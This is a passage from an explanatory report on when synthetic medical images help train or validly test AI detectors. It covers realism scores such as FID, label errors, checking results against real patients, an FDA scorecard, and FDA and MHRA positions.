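A realistic image adds nothing new if it copies one of the hospital's 100 pneumothorax patients. A generator trained on those patients can still help by combining features from different patients, such as one patient's small collapse with another's chest shape. But it can't reliably learn about a kind of collapse that none of the 100 patients had.

Kumarasinghe and colleagues saw signs of this problem in skin images. They generated 275,472 images of seven kinds of skin lesion, using 16 combinations of training stage and guidance strength. The combination with the best FID also produced the images closest to the training photographs.

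Unrealistic images can help by keeping a model from relying on details that don't matter. Ordinary augmentation already does this by tilting or darkening scans, though few patients' scans look that way. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) describes a more extreme version, in which researchers repainted synthetic photographs in other visual styles. This worsened the FID, but a classifier trained only on synthetic images was most accurate when 80% of them were repainted, and most robust to damaged photographs when all of them were. Repainting would be riskier for radiographs, because the texture it changes may be the sign of disease. The same concern applies to *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026), in which the satellite images with the worst FID and human ratings still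 improved a mapping model when added to real ones.

Wrong labels can outweigh any benefit from realism. Suppose the hospital adds 5,000 synthetic pneumothorax images and 20% of them show healthy lungs. The detector would train on 1,000 healthy chests labelled "pneumothorax", ten times the number of real cases. Dutt and colleagues found a severe case of this problem when they trained classifiers on synthetic images alone. The AUC for detecting fluid around the lung was 0.38 with Flux.1's images, which is worse than guessing, and 0.84 with either Sana's images or real ones.

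FID can also miss a property that the task depends on. Sedykh and colleagues inserted synthetic kidney tumours into 160 healthy CT scans. One method drew each slice of a tumour independently, and another used the two preceding slices as a guide. Their FIDs were almost equal, at 66.7 and 66.0, but the brightness of the independently drawn tumours changed almost four times as much from slice to slice. Adding the scans with these tumours to a training set of four real tumour scans lowered the average Dice score from 0.844 to 0.774. Adding the scans made with the guided method instead raised it to 0.855 and cut the false-positive rate from 16% to 3%. Both methods used the same healthy scans, so the extra anatomy can't explain the difference. A fully three-dimensional generator had a worse FID, at 80.8, but performed about as well as the guided method.

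The amount of real data also limits what synthetic images can add. In the same study, using eight real tumour scans instead of four raised the Dice score by 0.044, four times the gain from the 160 connected synthetic tumours. But the extra real scans didn't reduce false positives, so the synthetic tumours were still useful. If the hospital could get even a few dozen more real pneumothorax cases from a partner, it should compare their value with thousands of synthetic ones.

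A strong baseline leaves less room for improvement but doesn't rule it out. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2026), adding synthetic melanomas to a training set with too few real ones raised the AUC on held-out real images from 0.925 to 0.945. Two dermatologists could tell the synthetic melanomas from real ones only 66.5% of the time, so the images that helped were fairly realistic. The study didn't compare them with less realistic melanomas, so it can't show whether their realism caused the improvement.

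### A better detector is not proof of correct images

Ravuri and Vinyals explain how a flawed generator can pass the direct test. If half of a generator's images were perfect and the other half were static with random labels, a sufficiently capable classifier could still learn the categories from the good images. The static wouldn't affect its answers because no real photograph looks like static. A generator that copied its training images would also pass.

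Two classifiers can also have the same accuracy even if one gives the correct category a much lower probability. A prediction counts as correct whether that probability is 51% or 99%. The difference could matter to a hospital that uses a detector's confidence to decide which radiographs a doctor reads first.

A benefit may not carry over to another model or disease either. Kumarasinghe and colleagues used each of 16 scores to select training images from their pool, then trained a classifier, Swin-B, on each selection. Selecting by FID gave the best results for vascular lesions but no measurable advantage over random selection for dermatofibromas, a rarer kind of lesion. They then combined the scores, giving each more weight for the lesions where it had worked well. This raised a measure weighted towards finding every case by about 0.015, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with selecting by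 FID. The advantage disappeared when they repeated the work with another classifier, ResNet-50.

The images may also be wrong in ways that the task doesn't test. Synthetic radiographs could improve the hospital's pneumothorax detector while showing the wrong number of ribs, because detecting a pneumothorax requires only the edge of the lung. The same radiographs would be poor training data for a model that finds rib fractures. Before relying on the improvement, the hospital should repeat the comparison with a second type of detector and report the results separately for small collapses and for patients without a chest drain.

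## What evidence is needed before synthetic images are used to test a medical AI?

When developers test a detector on synthetic images, errors in the images can make the test results wrong. A fault in the image generator could lead a manufacturer to release a detector that misses too many lesions, or to abandon a good one.

### A precise estimate of the wrong rate

Suppose a detector finds 90% of lesions in patients but 97% in synthetic images, because the generator makes lesions more conspicuous than real ones. With 1,000 synthetic cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 96% to 98%. Generating 10,000 cases would narrow it to between 96.7% and 97.3%, but the detector would still find only 90% of lesions in patients. A hospital that trusted this test would expect the detector to miss 30 of every 1,000 lesions, when it would actually miss 100.

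A modest change in appearance could cause this. Suppose the detector scores each image and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, and the scores for images with lesions follow a bell curve. Increasing all of those scores by 0.6 standard deviations would raise the detection rate from 90% to 97%.

The wrong mix of cases can produce the same 97%. Suppose half of patients' lesions are small, and the detector finds 82% of small lesions and 98% of large ones, which averages 90%. If only one synthetic lesion in 16 is small, the detector will find 97% of the synthetic lesions, even if every image is perfectly realistic. Developers can correct this by calculating the detection rate for each size and weighting the results by the mix in patients. But 1,000 synthetic cases would include only about 62 small lesions, so the margin of error would grow from 1 point to about 5. Reweighting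 also won't correct the result if the synthetic lesions are more conspicuous than real lesions of the same size.

To match the difficulty of real cases, developers need to compare the full distributions of lesion size, contrast and position in synthetic and real images, including the faint and unusual cases. A radiologist's impression is not enough, because people are poor at judging whether a set of images has the right distribution, as Tam and Engelhardt point out. Developers also shouldn't choose the test set on which their detector does best, because making data more realistic by including rare cases or more varied patients can lower a model's average performance, according to Becker and colleagues.

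### Is the lesion really there?

Wrong labels usually make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose a detector finds 90% of real lesions and raises false alarms on 10% of lesion-free images. If 10% of the images labelled "lesion" show none, it will appear to find only 82% of lesions. Wrong labels can also hide the effect of unrealistic lesions. If the synthetic lesions are so conspicuous that the same detector finds 97% of them, but 8% of the images labelled "lesion" show none, the measured rate will be about 90%, the same as in patients.

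Radiologists can check the labels, but if the hospital keeps only the images in which a radiologist can see the collapsed lung, it discards the subtle cases that are most important to test. With a real patient, a later CT scan can confirm a collapse that was almost invisible on the radiograph, but no such scan exists for a synthetic patient.

Physics-based simulation avoids this difficulty because engineers insert the lesion themselves. The review by Sizikova and colleagues includes the FDA's VICTRE project, a virtual clinical trial comparing digital mammography with digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into slices. VICTRE's software starts with a digital breast, adds a lesion of known size and position, and simulates the paths of individual X-ray photons. Simulating fewer photons imitates a lower radiation dose. A related FDA dataset, M-SYNTH, contains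 simulated mammograms for comparing AI systems across breast types, levels of lesion visibility and doses.

The simulated VICTRE trial, mentioned earlier, reproduced the result of a clinical study of hundreds of women, which is good evidence for using simulation to compare two imaging methods. Such comparisons can tolerate some errors, because an error that makes both methods look five points better leaves the difference between them unchanged. The match doesn't establish that a trained detector would find the same share of lesions in simulated breasts as in real ones.

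Even when a simulated lesion is known to be present, it can be easier to find than a real one because it is too smooth or its surroundings are too uniform. The simulated head scans that Kahaki and colleagues examined all came from one digital head, with variations in the arteries at the base of the brain. On one measure of similarity to patients' scans, where 1 is a perfect match, the contrast-enhanced scans scored 0.03. Mammograms from two learned generators scored 0.78 and 0.90 on the same measure. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the head comparison used only average brightness and the mammogram comparison used features from a neural network. Still, they suggest that simulation can provide labels known to be correct without realistic variety.

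Researchers can insert a modelled lesion into a real scan, so that the anatomy comes from a patient and the lesion's size and position are known. The inserted lesion still has to blend into the tissue as a real one would, or the detector may find it by its edges.

### Running the same detectors on real cases

The most direct evidence for a synthetic test set's validity is that detectors perform the same on it as on real patients. Testing with one detector is not enough. In the example of the cancelling errors, a second detector with a different false-alarm rate would probably have exposed the errors.

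The table gives hypothetical detection rates for three detectors.

| Detector | Real patients | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 93% |
| B | 85% | 95% |
| C | 90% | 97% |

The synthetic and real detection rates put the detectors in the same order and are perfectly correlated, so a developer could reasonably use these images to choose among A, B and C. But the synthetic rates are 7 to 13 points too high and would be misleading on a product label. Converting them to real rates is also risky, because each synthetic point corresponds to 2.5 real ones, so a 1-point margin of error becomes 2.5 points. The conversion could also fail for a fourth detector. If it relied more on sharp edges, it might find 98% of the synthetic lesions but only 84% of the real ones.

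Showing that a detector performs equally well on synthetic and real cases takes many real cases. With 1,000 synthetic cases and the hospital's 100 real ones, the 95% interval for a measured gap of 7 points would run from about 1 to 13. If the true detection rates were both 90%, the hospital would need about 310 real cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates agree to within 5 points, however many synthetic cases it generated. With those 310 real cases, it could directly measure the detection rate on real cases to within about 3 points.

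A synthetic test set doesn't reduce the number of real patients needed if developers validate it for only one detector and one overall rate. It becomes worthwhile if they can reuse it to test later versions of the detector, or to study conditions that they can't vary in patients. Each new version still needs some testing on real cases, because it may respond differently to whatever distinguishes the synthetic images from real ones.

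Agreement also has to hold within subgroups. Suppose a detector finds 82% of small lesions and 98% of large ones in patients, but 90% of each in synthetic images. If small and large lesions are equally common, the overall rates match and the synthetic test hides the detector's weakness on small lesions. The same applies to images without disease. Skin folds can look like the edge of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so a generator that rarely draws them will make a pneumothorax detector look too good. If the detector raises false alarms on 3% of synthetic healthy chests but 10% of real ones, a hospital would expect 297 false alarms among 9,900 healthy patients and get 990.

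Published comparisons suggest that performance on synthetic images can be either better or worse than on real ones. A synthetic test would have underrated Heidarikahkesh and colleagues' breast MRI model by 7 points, though with only 69 cancers the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 16. Myong and colleagues' radiologists did better on synthetic enlarged hearts than on real ones, but worse on synthetic lung masses. Radiologists may not respond to synthetic images as AI models do, but these results are a good reason not to apply a correction measured for one disease to another.

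Developers should also state the conditions under which they checked the agreement. The hospital might report that its images represent frontal radiographs of adults from two scanners, with collapses between 1 and 4 cm wide. It might add that the images are suitable for comparing detection across those sizes but not for estimating the detection rate in patients. Anyone who used the images to test a detector for newborns would then know that the evidence didn't cover that use.

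### Editing one detail of a real image

Synthetic images can reveal a detector's weakness even if they don't represent a whole population. A developer can change one detail of a real image and see whether the detector's output changes, using each patient as their own comparison.

The hospital could use this method to find out whether its detector relies on chest drains. Earlier research found that a model predicted pneumothorax with higher confidence when a drain was visible, even in patients without a pneumothorax. But patients with drains differ from others in many ways, including how ill they are and how technicians take their X-rays. Removing the drain from an image and changing nothing else separates the drain's effect from those differences.

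Suppose the detector flags 70 of the hospital's 75 pneumothorax cases with drains, but only 45 after an editing program paints out the drains. As a control, the hospital should also have the program repaint a similar area elsewhere in each image without removing anything important. If the detector still flags 69 cases after the control edit, the missing drains probably caused most of the drop. If it flags only 50, it is probably reacting to traces of the editing. A radiologist has to confirm that the collapsed lung is still visible in each edited image, since the program may repaint the edge of the lung along with the drain.

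The test would reveal a reason the detector fails, but it would not measure how often patients would be affected. A drain usually lets the lung partly re-expand, so an untreated collapse may look quite different. The result (45 of 75) therefore would not show that the detector finds 60% of untreated collapses.

When a detector is tested on edited images, a failure is more informative than a pass. If a radiologist agrees that an edited image is plausible and clearly shows a pneumothorax, a detector that misses it has a real weakness, even if such cases are rare. A pass shows only that the detector handled the changes someone thought to make.

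### The seven criteria of the scorecard

*Scorecard for synthetic medical data evaluation* (Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the FDA, proposes a standard report to accompany synthetic medical datasets. The report centres on seven criteria, the 7 Cs, which the table applies to the hospital's radiographs. Software by Kahaki and colleagues implements most of the proposal.

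| Criterion | What it covers | Example | Can a realism score inform it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruence | Match between the synthetic and patient distributions | FID against real radiographs | Yes |
| Coverage | Variety, range and valid new cases | Spread of collapse sizes | Partly, if the score measures variety |
| Constraint | Respect for anatomical, clinical and other rules | An unbroken lung edge | No |
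| Completeness | Presence of the information the task needs | Age, X-ray angle, outline of the collapse | No |
| Compliance | Privacy, file formats and other requirements | Risk of re-identifying a patient | No, though similarity to training images can be a warning |
| Comprehension | Clarity of the documentation | Which patients the generator learned from | No |
| Consistency | Stable quality across subgroups and over time | Separate results for women and men | Partly, if calculated for each group |

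Zamzmi and colleagues list FID, PSNR, SSIM and precision under congruence, so the best-known realism scores mainly inform one of their seven criteria. They consider congruence necessary as a first step but not sufficient. That requirement is reasonable for a test that estimates performance in patients, but too strict for simulated images used to find the dose at which a detector starts to fail, where a consistent trend may matter more than a close match to real images.

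Some of the suggested measures also need care. Zamzmi and colleagues list the Inception Score as a measure of coverage, but it uses no real images. They also suggest the volume of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the images' points in feature space. With a single feature, this volume is the distance between the lowest and highest values. If the values run from 0 to 4, adding one badly distorted image at 100 makes the coverage appear 25 times as large.

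For constraints, Kahaki and colleagues calculate a violation rate:

CVR = (1/N) Σ maxₖ I(sᵢ, cₖ)

Here I is 1 if synthetic image sᵢ breaks rule cₖ and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum over the rules counts an image once, however many rules it breaks. The overall rate can be much higher than the rate for any single rule. If each of ten rules is broken independently in 3% of images, about 26% of images break at least one.

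In their demonstration on tissue images, most rules required a feature to stay within the range found in patients' images, and individual features broke these rules in about 1% to 5% of synthetic images. These rates should be compared with how often new real images would break the same rules. The reference set contained 16 patient images, and a new real image would fall outside a range set by 16 independent images about 12% of the time. The synthetic images may have done better because the generator worked from the cell outlines of those same 16 images. A range check can also pass an image with normal brightness and impossible anatomy, so the hospital would need explicit rules about ribs, lungs and drains.

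Simulated images are easier to document than generated ones. *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting* (Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) explains that a simulator has explicit settings for tumour size, noise and dose, while a learned generator depends on parameters that are hard to interpret. This earlier version of the proposal also suggests combining the measures for each criterion into one score and setting thresholds from patient data. For example, if patients' images score between 80 and 85 for coverage, a synthetic set would be rated good at 80 or above and low below 70. Kahaki and colleagues' software keeps the measures separate, which is safer for test sets because a good combined score could hide the absence of small lesions.

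Besides the seven criteria, the full scorecard includes the intended use, known limitations, studies with human readers and results on a specific task, so the hospital could use it to report its comparison of detectors on real and synthetic cases. Without such results, a good scorecard is weak evidence that a test will be accurate. Kahaki and colleagues are still studying how their measures relate to performance on medical tasks.

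### What the FDA and the MHRA have said

The FDA treats synthetic data as a possible supplement to patient data. According to *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI*, its programme aims to study the "possibilities and limitations" of such supplements. The agency lists VICTRE and M-SYNTH in its catalogue of regulatory science tools, but the listing doesn't commit it to accepting simulated results in place of clinical ones.

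The FDA's general guidance on AI-enabled devices is still unfinished. The agency published a draft in January 2025, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the lower-priority B-list. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that contain generative AI. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes the proposed approach to evaluation as combining non-clinical benchmarking with clinical confirmation before a device goes on sale. Although the discussion paper addresses a different subject from synthetic test data, a synthetic test set could plausibly contribute to the benchmarking. It could not provide the clinical confirmation.

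The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has addressed synthetic data more directly, though not in official guidance. It convened an expert group with the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, and *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's conclusions. The group focused on tables of patient data and excluded images, but noted that some of its principles might inform later guidance on images.

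Reich and colleagues advise that evidence for regulators should rarely be purely synthetic, and that manufacturers should generally rely less on synthetic data as a device's risk increases. They distinguish four levels of reliance, from supplementing an already large real dataset to depending mainly on synthetic data with no further real evidence or expert adjustment. Adding 50 synthetic cases of rare, small collapses to a test on thousands of real radiographs would be near the lowest level. Testing a detector only on 5,000 generated radiographs would be at the highest level, and the manufacturer would need a very strong justification.

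They accept synthetic data for testing rare but dangerous situations, and ask manufacturers how they separate acceptable extrapolation from unsafe generalisation. They also ask whether the synthetic data are independent enough of the data used to train the device, and how the generator differs from the device's model. The last question matters for images because a detector and a generator built on the same network could share blind spots.

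On privacy, Reich and colleagues recommend putting fidelity first and restricting who can see the data, instead of adding noise or suppressing details during generation. This approach suits a test set well, since developers should restrict access anyway so that nobody trains on it, but it would not suit radiographs that the hospital wants to publish.

A device can go on sale with some uncertainty remaining if the manufacturer has a plan to resolve it. Reich and colleagues encourage manufacturers to collect data on real-world performance over the five years before re-certification. If the hospital's synthetic test predicted that detection would fall from 98% for large collapses to 82% for small ones, the hospital could compare both figures with the results in its patients. It would need to confirm cases independently of the detector, such as with follow-up scans, or it would not count the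 collapses that the detector and the radiologist both missed.
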